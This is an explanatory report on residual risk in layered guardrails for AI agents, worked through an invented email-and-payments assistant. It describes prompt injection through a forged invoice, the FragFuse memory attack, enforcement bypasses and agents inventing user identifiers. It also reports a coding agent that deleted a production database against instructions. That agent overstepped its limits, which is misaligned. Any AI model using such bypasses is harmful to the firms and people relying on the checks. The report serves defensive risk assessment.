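# Residual risk in layered AI guardrails: what remains when every layer is correctly installed

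## What layered guardrails are and what residual risk means

A large language model produces text. An agent wraps such a model in software that lets it also act by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that send an email, move money or change a file. Companies that deploy models and agents rarely rely on the model's training alone to prevent problems, so they add guardrails. A guardrail is a check outside the main model's training that can allow, block, change or escalate an input, an output or an action. A typical deployment uses several in the hope that later ones will catch what earlier ones miss.

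Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Standards bodies define it more formally, which matters when assessing a real system. The troublesome part is the risk that remains even when every layer is correctly installed. For example, every check can run and the software can act on every verdict, but a harmful email can still go out.

### One request through the stack

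In this invented example, a firm gives its staff an assistant that handles email and payments. A user asks it to pay a plumber's March invoice and send the plumber a confirmation.

The request first goes through an input check, a guardrail that reads what the user sent. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a worked guide for an imaginary private equity firm, gives its assistant two rounds of input checks. The first looks for personal details such as card numbers and for violent or sexual content. The second looks for off-topic questions and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. The jailbreak check is a classifier, a learned model that estimates whether content or an action violates the policy. The guide sets its confidence threshold at 0.7. The policy is the written or coded statement of what the guardrails must allow and block, here a configuration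 that lists each check with its settings.

An input check may still be running when the model starts to act. In OpenAI's agent software, input checks run alongside the model by default to save time, so the model may already have run tools when a check triggers. A developer has to turn on blocking mode to make the check finish before the model starts.

The dispatcher comes next. It chooses the agent, model, check or tool for the next step. In OpenAI's guide, the dispatcher is a language model, a "triage agent" that reads short descriptions of three specialist agents and hands the conversation to one of them. The plumber's invoice goes to a payments agent, whose model works out that it should transfer £840 to a certain account.

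No money has moved yet. The model has only named a tool and filled in the parameters, and the application's own code makes the call. There is room for a gate between the proposal and the call, where the system allows or blocks the proposed action before it takes effect.

The first thing at the assistant's gate is a rule layer, a guardrail that applies fixed, hand-written conditions and gives the same verdict on the same input. The firm's policy has three rules:

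- no personal data to unapproved recipients
- a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient
- nothing sent after the user revokes the assistant's access

A sum and a lookup are enough to check the last two. The first also needs a classifier, either a person or a program, to recognise personal data in free text.

The next guardrail is a judge, a classifier made from a general language model and a prompt for a verdict. *SafeHarness* (2026) includes one such prompt, which instructs the model to act as a safety guardrail and answer with exactly one of three words: SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE. The model receives the proposed tool call and at most 500 characters of context. SAFE lets the call through, UNSAFE blocks it, and UNCERTAIN sends it to a second prompt for deciding whether the call came from the user's own wishes or from a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted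 in material the agent reads. An email thread about a disputed invoice can easily exceed 500 characters, so a judge of this kind may assess a payment without seeing the dispute.

If the gate allows the transfer, the tool runs and sends the money. The tool's output may also need checking, since text from outside may carry an injection. The local guardrail component in *MAS-Guard* (2026) therefore intercepts tool results as well as user inputs, tool calls and the agent's responses. The confirmation email is a second tool call and goes through the gate separately.

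Last, an output check reads the assistant's final answer before the user sees it. It can stop a bad answer, but it can't reverse a payment already made. A log records the whole sequence, but it has limits. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the log in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded in the outside world.

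### What counts as a layer

A layer is one guardrail in a stack, and it counts separately only if it makes its own decision. By that definition, not all eight components in that walk are layers. The log makes no decisions, and the dispatcher blocks nothing, although its choices can determine which layers see a request. The two prompts in *SafeHarness* are harder to classify. The second makes its own decision, but only on calls that the first marked UNCERTAIN, so a harmful call that the first marks SAFE is checked by only one layer there.

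The most common miscount involves the model itself. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) surveys how developers enforce policies on systems built from language models and finds that many write the policy into the model's prompt and treat that as enforcement. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" policy enforcement. In one of her examples, a dispatcher's prompt tells it never to share personal data and always to verify claims, but nothing outside the model enforces either instruction. She also attributes to this practice a real incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

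Security engineers often picture defence in depth as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Baracaldo compares a language model to a donut, with one hole made up of random errors, jailbreaks, injections and unreliable obedience to prompts. Prompting the model to follow the policy leaves the hole unchanged. She recommends retraining the model on the policy (the donut with sprinkles), which shrinks the hole, but no known method closes it. Even after retraining, the model counts as only one slice of the cheese.

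This seems right however well the training works. A model that refuses 99% of bad requests is much better than one that refuses 80%, but in both cases a single decision stands between the request and the harm. Baracaldo counts the model as one layer, while a count of guardrails covers only what is outside the model and so leaves it out. Under either count, a better prompt doesn't add a layer.

When Microsoft introduced a specification for controlling agents, it described security as currently scattered across system prompts, framework callbacks, application code, content classifiers and policy engines. A firm that counts all five as layers has to remove system prompts from the list, because they can't stop anything by themselves, and then check whether each of the other four can.

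A separate decision can still be a bad one. Baracaldo reports that the FragFuse attack, which hides a forbidden instruction by scattering pieces of it through an agent's long-term memory, beat four agents whose access rules were written in their prompts. It also beat three purpose-built guardrail systems, GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent. She concludes that ordinary code should enforce any rule precise enough for it, and that learned checks should handle policies too fuzzy to enforce any other way, such as "don't flatter the user". She also advises against using a model to guard itself. A second call to the same model with a judge's prompt would count as a layer, since it returns its own verdict, but a firm has to test whether it fails independently of the first call.

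### Correct integration

Integration is correct when every covered request reaches the intended checks and the system acts on their results as designed, though either condition can fail.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, start from the observation that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. An agent often has other routes to the same effect, such as a direct network connection that skips the tool channel, and their measurements confirmed that actions on such routes take effect without any policy evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed a fault of this general kind, in which a misconfiguration had left machines in a partner's test environment with live internet access that neither company knew about. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested approval pauses,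 cancellations and timeouts in six widely used agent frameworks. The names of these controls imply that nothing under the stop takes effect while the stop is on, but none of the six frameworks fully delivered this.

These integration faults are serious and apparently common, but they are not residual risk as this report uses the term. When Toyoda and colleagues class an action as "checked", they mean only that it crossed a point of enforcement. They make no claim that the control decided correctly or that the policy was any good. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an action is checked, because the control can still decide wrongly or the policy can be poor.

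Microsoft's list of limitations includes an example of each. In the first, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files. The toolkit allows actions by default, so every action passes, while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". Loading the files fixes this integration fault. In the second, the policy is loaded and permits the agent to read a database and post to the chat service Slack. The agent reads the customer list and posts it in a public channel. The toolkit checks both actions and correctly allows them because no rule forbids either one, so there is no integration fault to fix.

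The email-and-payments assistant can go wrong in the same two ways. If an old payment tool still connects to the bank without going through the gate, any transfer it makes is an integration fault, whatever the amount. The assistant could also email the firm's unreleased price list to a competitor. That message would pass through the gate, and all three rules would allow it because it contains no personal data, moves no money, and is sent while the user's access is still active.

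Whether a gap is an installation fault or a residual risk sometimes depends on the written design. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns developers that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks only on the tools that carry them. If a firm's design requires the input check to cover every agent, the installation is faulty. If the design specifies only the first agent and the firm accepted that limit, the installation is correct and the uncovered agents contribute to the residual risk. The software is identical in both cases, so nobody can judge whether it is correctly installed without a written design.

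The distinction also affects what a test can show. An engineer can find many integration faults by sending an action that the policy forbids and checking whether it gets through. But because nobody thought to forbid the price list, this test won't reveal that problem even if the system passes every time.

### Four sources of residual risk

From here on, we assume that the assistant proposes 100,000 actions a month and that the firm would want to stop 500 of them, or one in 200, if it could look at each one with full knowledge. We invented these figures to make the arithmetic easy. The 500 are not the same as the actions the firm's three rules forbid. The other 99,500 are legitimate, and they matter too, because a guardrail that blocked everything would stop all 500 harmful actions but leave the firm without a working assistant.

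With integration correct, harmful actions can still get through for four reasons.

**The policy.** The price list is a policy gap, a harmful case that the policy, read correctly, does not forbid. A rule can also be overbroad, either blocking legitimate cases or permitting harmful ones. For example, the firm's permission is overbroad if it approves an entire accountancy practice to receive personal data when only one accountant there needs it. More accurate classifiers would fix neither problem, because they would only enforce the same text more faithfully.

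**Classifiers** can misjudge a case that a rule does cover. Suppose an email to an unapproved recipient mentions that "the new hire in Leeds" is off for chemotherapy. The email contains no name or number, and the classifier finds no personal data. This is a miss, a violation that a guardrail does not stop. The price list was not a miss, since it violated no rule, so a firm that measures only misses will not detect it. The opposite error is a false block, in which a guardrail stops a legitimate input, output or action. For example, a guardrail might block the plumber's confirmation because it quotes an invoice number that looks like a phone number.

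**Dispatch.** The plumber request involves both a payment and an email. A dispatcher built from a language model may send it to the payments agent one time and the email agent the next, even if the wording is the same. The design may permit both routes, but if the two agents have different checks, the route determines which checks apply. For workflows with several agents, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, so that every route to the payment tool goes through the same check. This reduces the problem considerably, although the agents may still give the judge different context.

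**Dependencies.** A dependency is a service or data source that a guardrail needs in order to decide. The assistant's gate has five:

| Service | What the gate needs from it |
|---|---|
| Identity service | Whether the user's grant of access is still live |
| Recipient directory | Whether this recipient may receive personal data |
| Payments ledger | How much has gone to this recipient today |
| Personal-data classifier | Whether the message contains personal data |
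| Judge | A verdict on the proposed action as a whole |

When one of these checks stops responding, the system either proceeds without it (fails open) or refuses to proceed (fails closed), depending on what its designers chose. Microsoft's toolkit fails closed when an error interrupts policy evaluation, and OpenAI recommends the same for cybersecurity work when a review times out. If the firm's system fails closed, the plumber and everyone else the firm meant to pay that afternoon must wait for their money.

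A service can also return outdated information, and then neither setting applies. Suppose a user revokes access at 10:00, but the identity service is still using permissions it copied at 9:55. The gate promptly receives a reply that access is still allowed and lets the email through.

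## Setting up the risk assessment

Before measuring any classifier, the firm decides what its risk assessment of the email-and-payments assistant will cover, who could be harmed, what each safeguard depends on, who is responsible for the result and how much residual risk it will accept. Standards and law shape several of these decisions, but they define residual risk differently.

### Residual risk in the standards and in EU law

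ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, advises committees that write product safety standards and defines residual risk as the risk "remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". In the guide, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. A lost £840 fits this definition of harm well enough, but a leaked diagnosis fits less easily, so a firm that borrows the definition should add privacy to it.

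Guide 51 also ranks protective measures, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. It puts design first because experience shows that even well-designed guards can fail. An AI guardrail is a guard in this ranking, so before the firm adds a judge, it should ask whether the assistant needs to be able to pay new accounts. A payment tool restricted to a fixed list of accounts would prevent wrong transfers to any account not on the list. We assume the firm rejects this option because it hires new tradespeople every week.

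Residual risk also depends on whose measures are counted. Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the electrical standards body IEC, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. A model vendor's test report covers only the risk left after the vendor's measures, but the firm has to answer for the risk left after its own.

ISO 31000 is general guidance on any kind of risk in any organisation. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), does not include residual risk among the eight terms it defines. According to BCMpedia's glossary entry *Residual Risk*, the 2009 edition defined it as the risk remaining after treatment and noted that it "can contain unidentified risk". ISO (2018) still tells organisations to document the "remaining risk", monitor and review it, and treat it further where appropriate.

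Item MANAGE 1.4 of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document negative residual risks to end users and to those who acquire the system downstream. It defines these as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this is narrower than the Guide 51 definition. If a judge stops nine wrong transfers in ten, the firm has mitigated the risk, so the tenth transfer is residual under Guide 51 but arguably not under MANAGE 1.4. The suggested actions in NIST's *Manage* narrow the difference by including risks with "minimal mitigation". However, they start from documented risks, so they leave out the unreleased price list until someone thinks of it. The 2009 ISO note covers that case, so it is useful to read the Guide 51 definition as including the note.

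The wording of MANAGE 1.4 may change. The web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress, partly because the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

The EU AI Act makes residual risk a legal matter. Article 9(5), which the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives as amended to July 2026, covers high-risk AI systems. The provider's measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. A system could pass on every hazard separately and still fail on the total. The article sets no number. It also has limits that an assessor should know:

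- It concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a purely financial loss may fall outside it.
- Article 9(3) restricts it to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.
- Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. Before that, the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 for systems embedded in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

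| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, section A | 2 August 2028 |

The Act covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, including those outside the EU that place AI on its market, but the Article 9 duty falls on the provider. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, so a firm that builds an assistant for its own staff can be one. Our firm probably has no Article 9 duty, because paying plumbers is not in the Annex III fields. It probably would have one if it let the assistant screen job applicants. Article 9(10) allows providers that already run internal risk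 processes under other EU laws to combine them with the Article 9 process. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists Commission guidelines on that provision as still to come.

### Five steps before any measurement

ISO asks for the assessment's boundary to specify the time, the location, and what is included and excluded. The firm includes the assistant's agents, the dispatcher, the gate, the five services the gate needs and the staff who edit supplier records. It excludes the bank's internal systems. Suppliers' mailboxes are harder to place because the firm doesn't control them, but their contents flow straight into the model. The boundary has to show that flow, or nobody will consider what a malicious invoice could do.

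**Who could be harmed, and how.** *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests listing the people who use the system and those it affects indirectly, writing down what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. The plumber values prompt payment, so late payment is a loss. The new hire in Leeds never uses the assistant but values privacy, so disclosure of the chemotherapy email is also a loss. Guide 51 adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which here would include a busy employee pasting in a long email thread and typing "pay this".

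**The assessment should record the assumptions behind each safeguard.** ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect" and wants analysts to report their assumptions to decision makers. The daily cap relies on the ledger listing each supplier once, because a supplier with two entries gets two caps. The revocation rule relies on the identity service having an up-to-date copy of the permissions. Assumptions should be specific enough that someone could find them to be false. "The judge is reliable" is too vague to test, but a tester could check in an afternoon whether "the judge receives the supplier's account number on file with every proposed transfer".

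**Each risk needs a named owner.** ISO describes risk owners as individuals with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. The head of finance owns the risk of wrong transfers because he can suspend supplier payments. The engineer who maintains the judge may understand the problem best, but she doesn't have that authority.

Under ISO's guidance, the firm sets its **acceptance criteria** at the start of the assessment and may revise them later. Setting them first matters because people tend to find a result acceptable once they have measured it. If the firm learns that three wrong transfers a month get through and only then sets a limit, three will seem sensible.

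Suppose that 20 of the 500 harmful actions the assistant proposes each month are transfers to the wrong recipient. The firm writes down these limits, all invented for the example:

- at most 1 of those 20 transfers goes through in a month
- at most 25 of the 500 harmful actions go through overall
- at most 995 of the 99,500 legitimate actions, or 1%, meet a false block

Like Article 9(5), this sets one limit for a single hazard and another for the whole system. A third limit, on false blocks, prevents the firm from meeting the other two by blocking nearly everything. The firm can compare its estimate with these limits only after the tests.

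### Four methods, one wrong transfer

An attacker gets into the plumber's mailbox and sends a second copy of the March invoice with a different account number. The assistant reads the later copy and proposes to pay £840 into the attacker's account. Only the judge could reject the payment, because it breaks none of the firm's three rules: the transfer contains no personal data, the sum is under the cap and the user's access is live.

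Ordinary errors can also send a payment to the wrong person. The model might copy a digit wrongly, or two plumbers with the same surname might be confused in the supplier records. Engineers have several established methods for finding such failures, and the methods differ in which ones they find.

In **failure modes and effects analysis**, the analyst lists every component, how it could fail and what effect each failure would have. In a common version, the analyst scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores to rank the faults. The method would find the miscopied digit and the confused supplier record. It also suits dependencies, since each service gets its own rows.

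The method could easily overlook the forged invoice because no component is faulty. The mailbox delivers the message, the model reads it correctly and the payment tool pays the account it is given. The method also usually takes faults one at a time, so a miscopied digit and a miss by the judge appear in separate rows even though the firm loses money only when both happen. The scores can also mislead, because a severe fault and a mild one can get the same result. Scores of 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 4 for detection multiply to 40, and so do scores of 2, 4 and 5.

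**A fault tree** starts from the harm and works backwards, joining causes with "and" and "or". Write *D* for the miscopied digit, *R* for the confused record, *F* for the forged invoice and *J* for a miss by the judge. Then:

wrong transfer = (*D* or *R* or *F*) and *J*

The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the harm. Here they are {*D*, *J*}, {*R*, *J*} and {*F*, *J*}, so every route needs two things to go wrong unless one causes the other. If the judge sees only the forged invoice, with no earlier account number to compare it with, the forgery also causes the judge's miss, and {*F*, *J*} shrinks to {*F*}.

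This is a valuable result, and a list of single faults would not show it. But the tree contains only the causes the analyst thought of, for a harm the analyst chose. A tree for wrong transfers won't show that the assistant can email the price list to a competitor.

**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, developed at MIT, looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that cause harm in some circumstances. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) notes that the method covers harm arising among components that each work "as designed". The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws who controls what, finds the unsafe control actions and then works out the scenarios that could produce them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to language models that call other software, uses a checklist of six ways for an action to go wrong. Applied to the assistant's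 transfers, it gives:

| The action is | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The plumber never gets paid |
| Incorrect | The money goes to an account the plumber doesn't control |
| Mistimed | The assistant pays before anyone confirms the new bank details |
| Out of sequence | The payment tool runs before the judge returns its verdict |
| Prolonged | Monthly payments continue after the contract ends |
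| Stopped early | The assistant pays one of two instalments and drops the other |

Using the "mistimed" row, the analyst identifies the forged invoice and a constraint that would prevent the loss, without finding anything broken. The constraint is that no payment goes to a changed account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and it generates a lot of documentation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. STPA can also miss any controller that the analyst left off the diagram, such as a bookkeeper who edits supplier records by hand.

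**Layer of protection analysis**, which comes from the chemical industry, takes a cause and a harm that another method has already found. It multiplies the frequency of the cause by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed:

frequency of harm = frequency of cause × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

A layer's failure probability is multiplied into the risk estimate only if the layer can prevent the harm alone, works independently of the cause and of the other credited layers, and can be audited. Practitioners usually also want the layer to fail at most one time in ten.

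The jailbreak check finds no jailbreak in the forged invoice. The daily cap limits the size of the loss but doesn't prevent it, and the output check reads the assistant's answer after the money has gone. The judge gets no credit either if its only evidence is the forged invoice, because its decision then depends on the cause. That leaves the firm with several guardrails but no credited layer for this cause. The phone call to the supplier would earn credit.

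Layer of protection analysis is strict enough to leave out some real protection. It would give no credit to a judge that caught half of all forged invoices, though such a judge would be worth having. It also can't identify the threat of a forged invoice in the first place. For an agent that acts on other people's messages, STPA seems the best place to start. A fault tree can then cover combinations of failures, and layer of protection analysis can keep the firm from counting layers that don't help. Failure modes and effects analysis is useful for the five services. The firm would still need to measure whether two layers are independent in practice.

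### STPA applied to a calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, even though there is no attacker and each tool works correctly.

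Their version of STPA derives losses from people's values and then goes straight to the behaviours that could cause each loss. For the calendar agent, this produced two requirements: notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the other attendees must be told promptly of every change. They then rewrote both as conditions that software can check: event details count as private from anyone who isn't attending, and each update must lead directly to one email per attendee.

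They proposed four kinds of rule to enforce such conditions outside the model. The rules always block some data flows or sequences of tool calls, require others, allow others without asking, and allow others only if the user confirms. They depend on labels that each tool supplies, such as whether a piece of data is private. Doshi and colleagues modelled this system in Alloy, a language for checking logical specifications, and had its analyser search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found private data leaking into an external email when there were no rules. It found no violations once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people.

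The proof covers only a small model, and an engine to enforce the rules on real agents was still future work. The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. If the calendar tool labels the medical appointment "public", the email can go out without breaking a rule. Doshi and colleagues accept that labels from an open market of tools would need some further basis for trust. Their method is still progress, because it replaces a vague hope that a classifier will recognise a sensitive email with a specific assumption about labels, which a tester can check.

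Firms with hundreds of scenarios to write will be tempted to have a language model do the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models were effective at working through the checklist. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such tools and found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports emailed with unresolved validation errors. A hazard list from one of these tools therefore depends on assumptions about the tool itself.

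### One row of the risk register

A risk register is the table in which a firm records its risks and what it is doing about them. Here is the complete row for the forged invoice, turned on its side, with invented evidence:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A transfer goes to an account that the supplier doesn't control |
| Cause | An attacker in a supplier's mailbox sends an invoice with a changed account number |
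| Safeguard | The judge reviews every proposed transfer and blocks a mismatch with the account on file |
| Assumption | The judge receives the account on file with every proposed transfer |
| Evidence | In a trace of 50 transfers, the account on file reached the judge in 31 |
| Owner | Head of finance, who can suspend supplier payments |
| Review trigger | A change to the judge's model, prompt or context limit; any confirmed wrong transfer; otherwise every three months |

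Many risk registers would list only the hazard, the safeguard and its status: "Transfer to wrong recipient. Judge reviews every transfer. In place." This entry is accurate, but it omits that the judge had no account on file for 19 of the transfers it reviewed in the trace.

The missing column changes the estimate of how many wrong transfers get through. Suppose the judge stops 19 of 20 wrong transfers when it has the account on file and none when it doesn't. A reader of the short register would expect 1 of the month's 20 wrong transfers to get through, which just meets the firm's limit. But the judge has the account on file only 62% of the time. If the 20 wrong transfers follow the same pattern, the expected number that get through is 20 × (0.62 × 0.05 + 0.38 × 1), or about 8.

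The assumption also shows the firm what it can fix. The firm could send the account number to the judge every time, or have ordinary code compare the two numbers and hold the payment if either is missing. If several rows depend on the same supplier record, sorting the register by assumption will group them, which sorting by safeguard would not.

Draft NIST guidance by Witte (2026), *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, has organisations use their technology risk registers as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. By that stage the readers are senior managers who have never seen the judge's prompt, and a long column of technical assumptions is easy to cut. If the firm cuts it, the summary should at least include the figure of 31 out of 50.

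## Deciding what each layer can guarantee

A safeguard entry such as "the gate prevents overspending" is as hard to test as "the judge is reliable". To turn it into a claim, the firm has to state which policy the layer enforces, which inputs or actions it covers, what it can observe when it decides, and which parts of the system have to work for its decision to be right. For the daily cap, the claim might read:

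The gate refuses any payment-tool transfer that would take the day's total to that recipient above the cap. This holds if the ledger lists every earlier transfer, each supplier has one entry, the clock is right, and no transfer can reach the bank another way.

This is clumsy, but a tester could check every condition in it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) asks anyone who offers an assurance about a guardrail to provide a similar list, and to separate what has been proved from what has only been measured.

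*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) builds gates for agents from small Python functions that read a tool call's parameters and the state of a database. The model writes the parameters, so a rule that relies on them alone works only if the model fills them in correctly. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that got past authentication checks by making up user identifiers. The firm's gate should therefore take the user's identity from the login session and never from the tool call.

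### Judging text in advance

Some guarantees are impossible however well the firm builds the layer. The theorem that shows this relies on decidable sets. A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given string is in the set. For example, the set of messages containing the words "price list" is decidable because a program can scan each message from start to end.

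No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. A program might run a calculation and delete a file only if the calculation ends. To know whether the file is safe, you have to know whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer that question for every program.

Amer and colleagues define a guard as any algorithm that takes a prompt and the model's output and returns "block" or "pass". The policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive, so only exactness is hard. They prove in Theorem 1 that a model that can emit any finite string has an exact guard if and only if the forbidden set is decidable.

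Half of the proof is immediate. If the forbidden set is decidable, the guard can run the deciding algorithm on each output and block any that belong to the set.

For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard, and take any string *w*. We can use the guard to find out whether *w* is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so we first have to find a prompt that can produce *w*:

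1. List all pairs of a prompt and a random seed, and run the model on each pair in turn.
2. Stop at the first pair that produces *w*. The search always ends, because the model can emit any string.
3. Give the guard that prompt together with *w*.
4. Read off the verdict, which is correct because the guard is exact.

This procedure works for every *w* and always finishes, so the forbidden set is decidable. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard.

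Any guard for an undecidable policy gets infinitely many strings wrong. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could list them and reverse the verdict on each, which would give a correct procedure for a policy that can't have one. If the guard never misses a violation, all of its errors are false blocks. Sampling the verdict at random doesn't help, because on some output the judge will be wrong at least half the time.

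The paper is a first preprint, but Amer and colleagues derive the theorem from long-established results in logic, and the proof is short enough to check by hand. However, the theorem tells the firm less than the paper's title suggests.

Deployed models stop at some maximum length, so they can't emit every finite string, and the theorem doesn't rule out an exact guard for them. If an email can have up to 500 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible emails. Because that number is finite, a complete list of the forbidden emails exists in principle, and a guard that checked against it would be exact. Nobody could write the list out, so the firm would need a shorter method, which might exist for a particular policy.

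A guard can be wrong on infinitely many outputs and still have a low average error in use. Amer and colleagues show this with a guard built from a finite set of outputs that covers more than 99% of what the model produces in practice. The guard passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else, so it never passes a forbidden output and wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of outputs. Such a guard exists for every policy, but building it requires knowing which outputs in the set are permitted. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can work that out for every such set.

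**Attackers** change the calculation because they choose their inputs. Suppose an attacker is behind 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's actions, gets a forbidden payment past the guard half the time, and takes £840 each time. The expected loss is at least 0.0001 × 0.5 × £840, or 4.2p per action. Over the firm's 100,000 monthly actions, the expected loss is at least £4,200, however low the guard's average error is. The same applies to decidable policies.

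Whether an exact guard exists also depends on the policy. A guard can exactly enforce a list of banned phrases, but if the model can emit all the relevant strings, no guard can block every false statement of arithmetic and no true one, or exactly enforce a policy that judges unrestricted programs by what they will do. Amer and colleagues also prove a version of this result for messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but they assume a recipient that runs any program perfectly with unlimited time and memory. They say the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

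If a vendor claims that its guardrail can block all harmful code, and only harmful code, just by reading it, the firm should ask what restrictions on the code make that possible. The theorem is no reason to think an ordinary content classifier is useless.

### Stopping actions as they occur

A guard has to predict everything a program will do from its text. A monitor, as Amer and colleagues define it, follows the program as it runs and can stop it before each action, so it only has to decide whether the next action is allowed given what has already happened.

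The monitor theorem resembles the one for guards. Here a policy is a set of forbidden histories, and every continuation of a forbidden history is also forbidden. An exact monitor exists if and only if that set is decidable. If the violation is an action on a fixed list, such as deleting a file, the monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list. It can therefore exactly enforce a policy that no guard can judge correctly for every program from the program's text. This works only if the monitor can observe and stop every action, and if someone has written the list.

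The monitor loses this advantage when the harm is in what a message says. Before an email goes out, the monitor has to decide whether its text is forbidden, which is the same problem the guard has. If the set of forbidden texts is undecidable, no monitor can be exact either. The firm's assistant takes both kinds of action. Software can check a transfer's account, amount and date against a rule, but any sentence in an email could do harm.

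Observing every action is difficult when an agent can run arbitrary commands. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a monitor for coding agents that runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. The monitor records the command's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. From these records it infers simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks the sequence against the policy. If the policy allows it, the monitor makes the command's changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

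The monitor also tracks where sensitive data goes. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the "sensitive" label has moved with the data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the monitor cautiously assumes that data may have passed between them.

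Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of their policy engine in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs. For example, adding a permissive rule can't override an existing denial, and refusing an action doesn't change the monitor's record of labels and privileges. But these proofs apply to the actions the software infers, which may be wrong. If it misreads a "copy" and fails to move the label, the engine can apply its rules correctly and still leak the inventory.

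They tested that translation but didn't prove it correct, so it may still contain mistakes the test missed. The test generated random chains of file operations with known data flows, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared the monitor's decisions and labels with the right ones. The guarantee also depends on the operating system's kernel, the recording software, the file-system layer, the proxy and Lean itself.

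On two benchmarks, the monitor blocked every attack in scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. This doesn't show that it blocks all attacks, because the scope excludes two kinds. The first is attacks that act through things the monitor doesn't trace in detail, such as database queries and background services, though the monitor can detect these and block them outright. The second is attacks that break no data-flow rule and do harm only through their meaning.

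### What a gate can enforce exactly

We took the firm's three rules from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which works out the policies a gate can enforce for an assistant like this one. Ray assumes that nobody can undo an action once the gate has allowed it. To enforce a policy exactly, the gate must prevent every violation, whatever the agent proposes, and must never block or alter any part of a compliant sequence of proposals.

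Ray proves that a gate can do this only for safety properties. In this technical sense, a policy is a safety property if every violation shows up in some finite history and nothing that happens later can repair it. The daily cap is one, because a transfer breaks it as soon as the total goes over the limit. *VIGIL* (2026) traces this limit to Schneider's earlier work on reference monitors, trusted components that nothing can bypass and that abort any event that breaks a policy.

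A gate cannot enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions violates such a policy, yet however many actions have been taken, the sequence could still turn out to comply. The gate has to allow each action, because blocking it would interfere with a sequence that might comply, so it ends up allowing the whole violating sequence.

No finite history can prove a violation of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", so a gate can't reliably enforce it. Suppose the assistant proposes to pay the plumber £840. If the gate allows the payment, the assistant may never send the confirmation, but if the gate blocks it, it may have blocked a payment that the assistant was about to confirm. Allowing the payment and waiting for evidence doesn't help, since the money has already gone and a confirmation could still arrive even after a year without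 one.

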